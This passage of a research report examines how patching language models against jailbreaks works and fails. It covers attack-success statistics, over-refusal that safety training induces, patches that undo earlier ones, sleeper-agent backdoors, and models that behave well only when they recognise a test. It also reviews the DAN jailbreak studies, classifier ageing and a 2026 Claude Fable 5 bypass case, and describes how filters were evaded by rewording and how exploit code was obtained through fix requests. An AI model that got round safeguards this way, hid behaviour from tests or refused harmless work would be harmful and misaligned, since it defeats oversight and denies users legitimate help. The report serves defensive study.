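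Yang and colleagues then used two outside test suites that tailor their attacks to the defence being tested. Attacks succeeded 8.1% of the time in one suite and 12.4% in the other, two to three times the rate in their own test but lower than against any of the three rival defences they tried. Both suites use the same kinds of office task as the training, so only the attacker was unfamiliar.

Zheng and colleagues used a wider mix of attackers in *ReSI*, their automated patch cycle for chatbots. They retrained four models on successful jailbreaks from three programs, including the attackers from *DARWIN* and MAGIC. The average success rate of X-Teaming, an attacker they kept out of the training, fell from 86.01% to 31.45% across the four models.

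| Defender | Inside attackers, or attacks like those in training | Outside attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 41.3% → 0.2% | 37.4% → 14.1% |
| Zheng and colleagues, mean of four models | 33.4% → 1.0% | 86.0% → 31.5% |
| Yang and colleagues | 36.4% → 4.2% | 8.1% and 12.4% after training |

In the first two rows, training cut the success of inside or similar attacks by more than 95%, but cut the outsiders' success by only a little over 60%. The tests differ too much for their agreement to mean much. The gap within each row matters more, because a developer who measured progress only with inside attackers would greatly overestimate it.

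Training against more varied attacks seems to help protect against unfamiliar ones. In *DARWIN*, the success rate of attack families left out of training fell from 54% to 26% as the attacker's library grew and the classifier kept training. When the library stayed at 50 methods, the rate fell only to 49%.

The outsiders' success fell in each of these before-and-after comparisons. If training had created failures faster than it removed them, at least some outsiders would probably have done better against the trained models. Training could still have created individual failures that don't show up in an average.

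### When a loop runs out of repairs

In *ReSI*, Zheng and colleagues accept a repair only if it makes the model safer and leaves it nearly as good as the original at following instructions and answering harmless requests. The loop ends when no candidate repair meets these conditions. The training can include examples from earlier repairs so that the model doesn't forget them, but their share starts at zero and stays there unless the search program raises it.

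The loop quickly ran out of acceptable repairs, after one accepted round for one of the four models, two rounds each for two others, and three for the last. By then, the models failed between 0.35% and 2.6% of the time on jailbreaks of the kind used in training, so by the loop's own measure, another round could improve little. But X-Teaming still succeeded between 17% and 43% of the time.

The gate also missed some damage. Because it didn't check knowledge or reasoning, the Ministral model passed even though its score on a test of difficult science questions fell from 71% to 66%. Adding such a test would be simple, but might make the loop stop even sooner. Zheng and colleagues designed their system so that researchers can also add new kinds of attackers, which could keep the loop running longer by exposing failures that the existing ones miss.

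## Experiments and incidents: fixes that created new failures

A fix can lower the average attack success rate while breaking something that used to work. Retraining can make a model refuse harmless requests, forget an earlier fix, or behave well only in situations that resemble the tests. Researchers have produced all three of these failures in experiments, and similar faults have appeared in public products.

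### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal is the best-measured side effect of safety training. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot that declines to explain "how to kill a python process", a harmless question about stopping a computer program.

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured over-refusal before and after safety training. They took a copy of Llama 3 8B that refused very little and trained it to refuse harmful requests. To keep it helpful, they mixed in harmless requests with proper answers. One version got about 22,000 general examples from the public Alpaca dataset, and the other got 248 examples written to resemble the harmful requests.

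| | Before safety training | After, with general examples | After, with matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests not refused (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| School maths questions refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database questions refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Harmless but risky-sounding prompts refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |

With the general examples, the model refused nearly every maths question. The matched examples nearly eliminated these refusals, but the model then complied with harmful requests more often and still refused most prompts that only sounded risky.

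Xue and colleagues blame what they call refusal triggers. Suppose a model is trained to refuse a request for help creating a fake testimonial video. It should refuse because the testimonial is fake, but it also learns to associate "create a video" with refusing. To test this, they rewrote the harmful training requests to remove the harm and keep everything else. The model refused 3.6% of these rewritten requests before safety training and 71.4% afterwards, even though harmless examples carried 80% of the weight in that training. When they reworded the requests until little of the original wording remained, the model still refused 45.4%.

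Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, describe a similar effect in terms of training updates. For a harmless prompt, let $m$ be the log probability of a refusal minus the log probability of a helpful answer. One small training step on harmful examples changes $m$ by roughly

$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,(g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{help}}) \cdot \bar{g}$$

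where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The $g$ terms are gradients, which give the direction in which an example pushes the model's weights: $\bar{g}$ for the harmful examples, and the other two for refusing or answering the harmless prompt. If learning to refuse a bomb recipe changes the weights in much the same way as learning to refuse a chemistry question would, $m$ rises and a chemistry student may get a refusal. Chen and colleagues found this kind of overlap in Llama 2 7B. They reduced over-refusal by removing the shared part from the updates on harmless examples, and kept the model's safety.

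Over-refusal is therefore an induced failure, but developers can measure and reduce it. It also doesn't seem to be an unavoidable result of making models safer. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) compared 21 models with downloadable weights and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it answered harmful ones with unsafe content. Qwen 2.5 7B had low rates of both (0.8% and 0.16%), while Airavata, an Indian model, had high rates of both (40.7% and 11.7%). The study compared different models on fixed prompts, so it doesn't rule out a trade-off within one model, such as the one Xue and colleagues found.

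Some of the strongest models still refuse many legitimate requests. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused harmless biology research prompts 91.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused them 41.7% of the time, though there were only 12 such prompts, each tried five times. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that models refused 43.8% of requests for help making a computer system harder to attack. Models refused more often when users explained that they had permission, perhaps because the explanation resembled a jailbreak. Over-refusal can itself reduce security, because it hinders defenders but not attackers who use unrestricted models.

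Safeguard classifiers can create new failures too, not just retraining of the main model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) sent 7,664 prompts to Claude Opus 5. A safeguard classifier stopped 794 of them, including 517 from sets labelled harmless. The model itself refused another 790.

Refusal rates can also fall from one version to the next. In *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well models simulate environments in text, Claude Fable 5 refused 80% of the items and Fable 5.1 refused 41%. That is still a high rate, but given the drop, this side effect doesn't seem to build up with every patch.

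To tune a patch, a developer has to look closely at requests similar to the one that caused the failure. *PatchBench* (2026) does this for repairs that alter a model's internal activity while it runs. It starts from 400 confirmed jailbreak failures and applies two checks that would suit any patch: whether the repair also stops paraphrases and translations of the harmful prompt, and whether the model still answers harmless prompts with similar wording.

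### Forgetting an earlier fix

A new patch can undo an old one. In *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025), researchers trained a small add-on patch to make Llama 2 7B less toxic, and the patched model gave toxic answers 43% of the time on their test. When they trained the same patch on two more risks, the toxic rate rose to 85%. When they instead froze each patch and stacked the next one on top, the rate reached 93%. The two versions gave safe answers 94% and 100% of the time on the last risk patched, so testing only the newest fix would have missed the rise in toxicity.

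The later patches caused the toxic answers to return, so this failure would add to $b$ in the counting model just as a brand-new one would. One might still call it an old failure, since the model could already produce toxic answers before anyone patched it.

Training unrelated to safety can also erase a fix. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 2 7B safety training, then trained it on one of three ordinary tasks. In a second version, they included some of the safety examples in the new training.

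| New training | Attack success without replay | Attack success with replay |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 maths problems | 66.0% | 0.5% |
| 5,000 film-review sentences | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| 10,000 programming tasks | 46.4% | 0.5% |

Their best replay method stores a few harmful prompts along with the scores $z$ that the safe model gave to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It then trains the model to minimize

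$$L = L_{\text{new task}} + \lambda\,\lVert f_\theta(x) - z \rVert^2$$

where $f_\theta(x)$ is the current model's scores for a stored prompt $x$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to preserve the old behaviour. For the maths training, 250 stored examples were enough. (*ReSI* can mix in examples from earlier repairs for the same reason.)

The model did worse on maths problems with replay, scoring 22.0% compared with 24.8% without it. In a harder test, Alssum and colleagues made a tenth of the new maths training data harmful. Replay cut the attack success rate from 76.7% to 2.3%, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.3% to 14.4%. Another method, which preserved the model's internal representations, was nearly as safe and refused only 3.0% of harmless prompts. But it failed when a fifth of the data was harmful, with attacks succeeding 55.6% of the time.

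Developers can also limit the damage by choosing the new training data carefully. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, trained Qwen 2.5 7B on 3,000 harmless examples taken from a larger set. Attack success rose from 2.1% to 12.7% when they picked the examples at random, and to 18.4% when they picked those with the strongest effect on the model's weights. Many of those high-effect examples called for very short answers, unlike the model's usual style. When they picked examples with a moderate effect, the rate rose only to 5.8%. This method needs no stored safety data.

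Models don't always forget their safety training either. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), AI agents kept their safety gains after further training to be more helpful. The paper suggests that safety and helpfulness overlap more for agents than for chatbots. For example, an agent that checks before deleting a file is both careful and useful, while a chatbot asked for a bomb recipe can't give the user what they want and also be safe.

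Patching a model can weaken its skills as well as undo earlier fixes. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that refusal training reduced the reasoning accuracy of two models by about 15 percentage points. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) recovered much of this kind of loss by rewriting the safety examples to resemble the target model's own output. With one refusal dataset, reasoning accuracy was 30.2% better than after ordinary fine-tuning. Part of the loss therefore seems to come from training on answers in another model's style, which developers can avoid, rather than from learning to refuse.

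### Good behaviour only where somebody tests it

More seriously, a patch may remove a bad behaviour in the tests but leave it elsewhere. Developers hear about over-refusal because users complain, but they may have no reason to look for a failure that no longer appears in the test results.

In a 2025 study, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic examined models that had learned reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. These models also misbehaved in unrelated ways. Safety training on chat-style prompts eliminated the misbehaviour in chat-style tests, but *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

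Dubiński and colleagues ran simpler versions of the experiment themselves. They used emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour tends to misbehave much more widely. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may also start giving dangerous medical advice. The team tested several remedies that earlier researchers had proposed, checking whether each still worked when a question resembled the bad training data.

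One remedy for misalignment caused by bad training examples is to mix in good ones. GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of standard questions, but to 22.3% when instructed to format its answers like code. In another test, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The resulting model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but misbehaved 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

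Another remedy, closer to a patch, is to train the model on good examples afterwards. After 10,000 of these, a GPT-4o model previously trained on insecure code almost never gave misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the code-style instruction, it gave them only about 0.4% of the time, though that was roughly ten times as often. The retraining greatly reduced misbehaviour in both settings, but it made what remained of the original failure harder to notice.

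The clearest case of a fix creating a new failure came from inoculation prompting. During training, the developer adds an instruction that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable, so that the model is less likely to learn it as a general habit. Anthropic found that this cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in its own training, and has started using it for Claude. Dubiński and colleagues tried it on data that leads GPT-4.1 to adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler when a prompt uses a particular answer format. Without inoculation, the model said its name was Hitler in 31% of tests with that format. With inoculation, it almost never did, but when the tester put the training instruction back, it did so nearly every time. Some instructions with the opposite meaning also brought the persona back. The same instructions had no consistent effect on models trained without inoculation, so inoculation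 seems to have created this sensitivity.

The results varied a lot between training runs, and a different inoculation instruction left a much narrower weakness. In an experiment by Dubiński and colleagues with deliberately wrong trivia answers, misalignment under the original instruction was 21.6% when GPT-4.1 learned from another model's answers and 11.6% when it learned from its own. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. Anthropic's training includes reasoning and probably uses the model's own answers, which may be why inoculation works better there.

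### Planted behaviours and models that recognize tests

The best-known evidence that safety training can hide a behaviour is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave normally until a trigger appeared and then do something harmful. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the harmful behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and training on attacks designed to bring it out. In some cases, training on these attacks taught the model to recognize its trigger more precisely, so it looked safer in tests while keeping the behaviour.

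Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour, and a natural one might be easier to remove. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives a practical reason for planting, which is that researchers then know what to look for. With naturally occurring misalignment, nobody knows for certain what the right answer is. But *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites Szablewski and colleagues, who found that results from studying the internal workings of models with planted behaviours depended strongly and unpredictably on how researchers had trained the models.

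*Sleeper Agents* shows that safety training can fail in this way, but not how often it would fail on behaviour that arose by accident. The reward-hacking study is better evidence on that point because the wider misbehaviour emerged from a fairly realistic training process. The study by Dubiński and colleagues falls in between, because they chose the bad training data but did not train the models to produce the wider misbehaviour.

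In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, trained models to avoid covert behaviour, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. Covert acts became much rarer, but the models also became more likely to recognize when they were being tested. If some of the improvement came from recognizing the tests, it may not carry over fully to ordinary use.

Showing that a patch *caused* a rise in test awareness is harder, because other kinds of training can raise it too. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examined 37 open models and attributed test awareness mainly to instruction tuning, the general training that teaches a model to follow requests, and less to size. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that awareness grows with size. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format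 to Context with Model Scale*, found that smaller models tend to identify tests by their format, while larger ones often reason about the situation. More realistic formatting might therefore fool a small model but not a large one.

These explanations can all be partly right, and comparing successive releases can't separate them. Here too, a copy of the model retrained on neutral material would show how much of the rise came from the safety training itself.

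### Gemini's image generator

In February 2024, Google added an image generator to its Gemini app, and within three weeks it stopped the generator from making pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, explained why in a blog post, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned the system to avoid the failures of earlier image generators, such as violent or sexual pictures and depictions of real people. It also wanted users around the world to see a range of people when they asked for, say, a group of football players.

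The tuning didn't account for requests where showing a range of people made no sense, including some about particular historical settings, so the system produced inaccurate pictures. It also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan gives no rates and no comparison with an untuned version, but he attributes the inaccurate pictures directly to the tuning, which makes them an induced failure. The refusals are the familiar side effect.

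Prompts for specific people and periods were an obvious thing to test before launch. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised staff better launch processes, evaluations and red-teaming, according to Michigan Public (2024).

### Grok's new instructions

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on the social network X. In July 2025, a few days after Musk advertised an update that would "significantly" improve its answers, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*).

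xAI's apology blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot, which was active for 16 hours, and said the language model itself was not at fault. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes this part of the statement. The update contained outdated instructions that told Grok to be blunt, not to worry about offending people, and to match the tone of the post it was answering. xAI said these led Grok to ignore its core values in order to be engaging, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. The company removed the code and reorganized the system around it.

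Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) pointed to a different instruction, added the weekend before, which told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. xAI removed the instruction on the day of the posts. Either way, xAI changed Grok's instructions, not its training. It also didn't present the change as a repair for a particular failure, so the change is only loosely a patch. On the company's account, the incident most resembles an ordinary software regression, in which an update accidentally brings back old code.

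Dubiński and colleagues tested nearly the same instructions, about bluntness and matching the tone of a post, on several versions of GPT-4.1. The instructions did not cause misalignment in the ordinary model or in one trained on secure code, but a version trained on insecure code with inoculation gave misaligned answers especially often. An instruction that is harmless in one model can therefore be dangerous in another, and developers should rerun safety tests after editing a system prompt, even if the model's weights haven't changed.

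## Observation: deployed models over time

In laboratory tests, researchers choose the attackers and tell them to keep trying. People who attack a public chatbot have their own reasons, stop when they like, and usually don't know what the developer has changed. The record of their attacks is messier than experimental data, but it shows what happens when people attack patched models outside the laboratory.

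### The "Do Anything Now" prompts

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By 8 January 2023 somebody had posted a jailbreak called "Do Anything Now", or DAN, which asked the chatbot to play a character free of OpenAI's rules. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied the jailbreaks that people shared in ChatGPT's first year. They gathered 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets, and found 1,405 jailbreaks among them.

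Most of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks did so only once, but 28 kept revising and posting them for more than 100 days. The busiest account shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days and soon began targeting GPT-4 and Google's Bard as well as GPT-3.5.

Shen and colleagues sorted the jailbreaks into 131 groups with similar wording. About 90% of the groups held fewer than nine prompts each. These small groups lasted 42 days on average, while the 11 larger groups lasted 208 days. They suggest that users copy and vary a prompt that works, while other prompts soon disappear.

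A jailbreak prompt can keep circulating after it stops working, so how long it circulates is weak evidence about patches. The researchers therefore tested the jailbreaks on three dated versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. They asked about subjects that OpenAI's policy prohibited and counted how often each version answered.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Question asked plainly | With jailbreaks from the 11 large groups | With jailbreaks from smaller groups |
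|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 64.4% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 61.4% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 16.2% |

Some of the questions were fairly mild, such as requests for financial advice, and GPT-3.5 answered about four in ten questions without any jailbreak, a share that hardly changed. The jailbreaks worked almost as well in June as in March, but far less well in November, when a typical jailbreak succeeded less often than asking plainly.

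The November version refused the blocked prompts even when the attached question was as harmless as 1 + 1. Shen and colleagues infer that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreak prompts. The safeguard apparently reacted to the jailbreak prompt rather than the question, and it was easy to evade. Light rewording raised the average success rate from 10.3% to as much as 38.8%, and that of the best prompt from 47.7% to 85.7%. An attacker usually needed fewer than ten rewordings to improve on the original. These were almost certainly old failures that the safeguard had not fixed, since the same prompts had worked on earlier versions without rewording.

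### Descent or separate invention

If people make new jailbreaks by altering blocked ones, a developer can prepare by training against close variants. Such training helps much less if people invent each jailbreak from scratch.

Wording is the main clue to how the prompts are related. "DAN" or "BetterDAN" is among the ten most distinctive terms in five of the 11 large groups, which suggests that many prompts come from a common source. But similar wording doesn't establish who copied whom, and a group that looks new may be an old idea reworded.

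The November patch probably had little to do with most of this variety, because nine of the 11 large groups had appeared by early April 2023, seven months before it. However, OpenAI may have patched the public ChatGPT site earlier without changing the dated versions that Shen and colleagues tested. Average prompt length peaked in June, September and November, all months in which OpenAI released updates, so attackers may have been adding material to get past new defences. But longer prompts were not significantly more successful, and the three matching months could be a coincidence.

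The November patch did create the conditions for selection. Among the smaller groups, the average jailbreak had succeeded 64.4% of the time in March, so even a perfect one would have succeeded only about 1.6 times as often. In November the average was 16.2%, but three prompts still succeeded more than 80% of the time, about five times the average. People may have posted these three before the patch, which would make them like the resistant insects already in a field when the farmer starts spraying, or afterwards, possibly having written them to beat it. The collection ended in December 2023, too soon to see whether users switched to them.

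Secrecy makes it harder to tell when a jailbreak first appeared. One group of jailbreaks, "Anarchy", took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit because the people sharing it had asked one another to keep it off public platforms. Anyone watching only Reddit would have dated it almost five months late and might have mistaken it for a response to a patch made in the meantime.

### How quickly a filter ages

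In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how long a safeguard classifier stays useful as jailbreaks change. Their dataset has about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, spread over ten months of 2023. They trained a classifier on the first month and did not update it. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

Weekly retraining prevented nearly all of this decline. Over the whole period the retrained classifier caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.8% for the frozen one, when each wrongly flagged one harmless request in 1,000. Retraining needed no new human labels. The classifier labelled each week's messages itself, and Piet and colleagues trained the next version on those labels.

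Self-labelling worked only with enough human-labelled data at the start. With one week of that data instead of a month, and with 1% of harmless requests allowed to be flagged, the self-labelled classifier caught 97.5%, slightly less than the 98.0% caught without any retraining. With retraining only every two months, the rate fell to 96.3%, while human labels kept it at 99.7%. An automated patch cycle can therefore reinforce its own mistakes.

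The success of self-labelling is also indirect evidence that new jailbreaks descend from earlier ones, because a classifier can label each week's jailbreaks correctly only if most of them resemble those it has already seen. Piet and colleagues also tested the retrained classifier on two kinds of program-written attack that were absent from the data. Among the attacks that drew a harmful answer, it caught only 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. If people had often switched to attacks that unfamiliar in 2023, self-labelling should have failed.

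But part of the resemblance comes from how Piet and colleagues built the dataset. They drew about 3,000 of the jailbreaks from just 76 prompts on JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on which ones worked. Popular and rising prompts appeared more often, so the same ones recurred. They also treated each prompt as new on the day its votes peaked, which makes its arrival look more sudden than it was.

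They also assumed that attackers ignored the classifier, so its decline can't be the result of people adapting to it, although people may have been adapting to OpenAI's updates. A filter in public use would probably decline faster, since attackers can learn from what it blocks.

One way to slow this ageing is to test what a prompt does instead of judging its wording. Piet and colleagues built a second detector that attaches ten known harmful requests to a suspected jailbreak and checks whether a model complies. It caught 51% and 79% of the effective program-written attacks, and its performance did not decline over the ten months. It was less accurate than the retrained classifier on ordinary jailbreaks, so Piet and colleagues suggest using it to alert human analysts to new types of jailbreak.

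### Successive versions of one model

Developers also replace the model itself. *Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of OpenAI's GPT, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models. It tested them with three automated jailbreak methods, deliberately misleading questions, and choices between a true answer and an invented one. Newer versions were not consistently more robust.

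GPT-3.5 is the clearest example. Its November 2023 version, which had blocked the DAN prompts, also resisted the automated jailbreaks best of the three versions tested. But it did badly at the simple task of judging whether a sentence was positive or negative.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Resistance to automated jailbreaks | Ordinary sentences judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Weaker | 87.4% |
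| November 2023 | Strongest | 18.9% |
| January 2024 | Weaker | 74.2% |

Random guessing would get about half of these sentences right. The November version often ignored the required answer format, so much of its low score comes from worse instruction-following rather than worse judgement. Liu and colleagues suspect that the new safety systems harmed other tasks. OpenAI may have changed many other things in the same release, so the comparison can't confirm this.

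They therefore ran a smaller experiment of their own, giving a Qwen 2 7B model safety training on about 20,000 examples. Afterwards, the model resisted all three jailbreak methods better but did worse on three of the classification tasks. This supports their explanation, although they trained no neutral copy for comparison.

The other models had mixed records. GPT-4's January 2024 version resisted all three jailbreak methods best, but its April successor was the weakest against one of them. The latest GPT-4o was generally better than its predecessors. In the Qwen family, the small 7B models improved. The newest 32B model refused plain harmful questions more reliably than earlier versions but resisted automated jailbreaks less well, so testing it with plain questions alone would have shown only the improvement.

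Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, followed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more closely, rerunning 12 attacks every two weeks from January to August 2024. On 16 February, OpenAI switched the default GPT-3.5 from the June version to the January one, and all but one of the attacks became less successful. Jailbreaks copied from the internet lost most of their effect, as did most of those that disguised the request with a code or a rare language. Programs that revise or mutate their attempts held up better. GPT-4's default version stayed the same throughout, and the attacks' success against it barely changed.

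Chu and colleagues found that the January version was harder to jailbreak, and Liu and colleagues found that it was easier, but they were comparing it with different versions. Customers on the default setting went straight from June to January and got better protection. Customers who had chosen the November version lost some when they moved to January. (The studies by Shen, Liu and Chu all come from overlapping teams at CISPA, a German security research centre, so their results are not fully independent.)

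One developer's patches also don't protect another developer's model. Chu and colleagues tested several jailbreaks, including one from a group that had been circulating since March 2023. It never worked on Llama 3, but it worked on every question they put to DeepSeek-V3, a model from late 2024.

### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures how hard it is to find a new attack, which success rates on old attacks can't show. Its measure is the time a skilled attacker needs. The report covers models released up to October 2025, and the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested.

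The institute compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the first system. Breaking the second took more than seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak. The institute expects a novice would need far longer. It concludes that breaking the best-protected models now takes longer and requires more sophisticated attacks, at least for some kinds of request.

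Each of these times comes from a single search, so luck could matter. Suppose the two systems were equally hard to break and an expert was as likely to succeed in one minute as in any other. The chance that the second search would last at least 42 times as long as the first is then

$$\frac{1}{1 + 42} \approx 2\%$$

Luck therefore probably doesn't explain the gap, although the institute picked this pair as an example, and large gaps are easier to find when there are many tests to choose from.

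It is harder to know how much of the gap is due to patching, because these were two different systems, not one system before and after a repair. The institute credits better safety training, extra monitoring, and more effort to find and quickly fix universal jailbreaks. A new filter could account for most of the seven hours even if the model behind it had gained new failures. Still, if repeated patching generally made systems easier to break, we would not expect the best-defended ones to take more work to break.

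Progress was very uneven. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find worked on some recent systems. Even within one model, safeguards against biological misuse were often much harder to bypass than those against other harmful requests, partly because some companies build filters for that subject alone.

More capable models were not reliably harder to break. The institute compared models' scores on a test of advanced science questions with how well they resisted human attackers in a public contest. Capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness ($R^2 = 0.097$). The institute thinks the effort a company puts into its defences matters most.

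The differences between companies were still large in July 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports tests of four models under identical conditions. The testers estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking each model for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testers' attempts. The identical conditions make this comparison fairer than one based on hours reported by different teams, but the tests cover a single date, so they can't show whether any of the four models had improved.

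### What changes besides the patch

How long an attack takes depends on the attacker as well as the system. The institute's experts have practised on many systems, so seven hours of their work in 2025 may represent a harder problem than seven hours in 2023. In that case, the times understate how much defences have improved. Automation can have the opposite effect. The institute's automated attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, took months to develop but then cost only a few hundred dollars per system, so the cost of breaking a filter depends heavily on whether development is included.

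The number of attackers changes too. Users of FlowGPT, one of the websites in the study by Shen and colleagues, specify which model each prompt is for. About 90% of the site's jailbreaks were for GPT-3.5 and fewer than 3% for GPT-4. People evidently prefer to attack models that are popular or free. A widely used model may therefore attract more new jailbreaks than an obscure one, even if its developer never patches it.

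Nobody has observed the same attackers working against both the patched and unpatched versions of a public chatbot over the same period, because users move to the new version when the developer does. A developer could approximate this comparison by keeping the old version running privately and randomly assigning paid red-teamers to one version or the other. If the red-teamers given the patched version tried more new approaches, the patch would probably be the reason.

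Researchers can test whether a failure is left over from an older version by replaying the new attack on that version, but only if the version has stayed the same. Chu and colleagues saw small changes in attack success on versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whose names hadn't changed, and they suspect that OpenAI was making unannounced updates. A company can also put a new filter in front of an old model. If the replayed attack then fails, an outside researcher may wrongly conclude that the weakness is new.

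## Case report: the Claude Fable 5 patch of June 2026

AI developers seldom announce that they have patched a particular failure, and they disclose the patch's drawbacks even less often. Anthropic did both in June 2026, after a jailbreak led the US government to restrict its newest model, Claude Fable 5, and the company took the model offline. Nearly all the measurements of the failure and its repair come from Anthropic itself.

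### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted organizations, for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public. When its safeguard classifiers block a risky cybersecurity request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

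Testers had spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. But *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites Anthropic's report that the UK AI Security Institute built a jailbreak for single messages within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days.

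Soon after the release, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have broken Fable 5. Anthropic disputed this in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, saying that some of the published answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources.

The claim that mattered came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. On Thursday evening Amazon told government officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards, and at least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At 1 p.m. on Friday, according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. An export-control order at 5:21 p.m. barred all foreign nationals from using the models,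 including those who worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut everyone off. The programmer Simon Willison, who had a script sending Fable 5 a message every minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m.

### How serious the bypass was

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her, and she describes it in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts for testing the fixes.

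Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The two accounts may describe the same thing, since a script that tests a repair has to run the attack the repair is meant to stop.

Anthropic then gave the same problems to weaker models, and several, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. All the models it tested, at least eight, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed nothing unique to Mythos. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that dozens of security experts made a similar argument in an open letter. But Moussouris says her colleagues had not read the Amazon report when they objected.

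Government officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities (Fortune, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) also reports Sacks's view that the order should end once Anthropic patched the jailbreak. But a source close to Anthropic said in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that the company had received no details and had never refused to fix anything.

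The published evidence favours Anthropic's account of what the researchers obtained. But the comparison covers only the flaws in the report, so it can't show whether the same approach would have got Fable 5 to find harder ones, which is what an official worried about Mythos would most want to know. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also links the order to a suspicion that a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos. The government may therefore have had a second motive, which makes the severity of its response a poor guide to the severity of the jailbreak.

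### The safety margin

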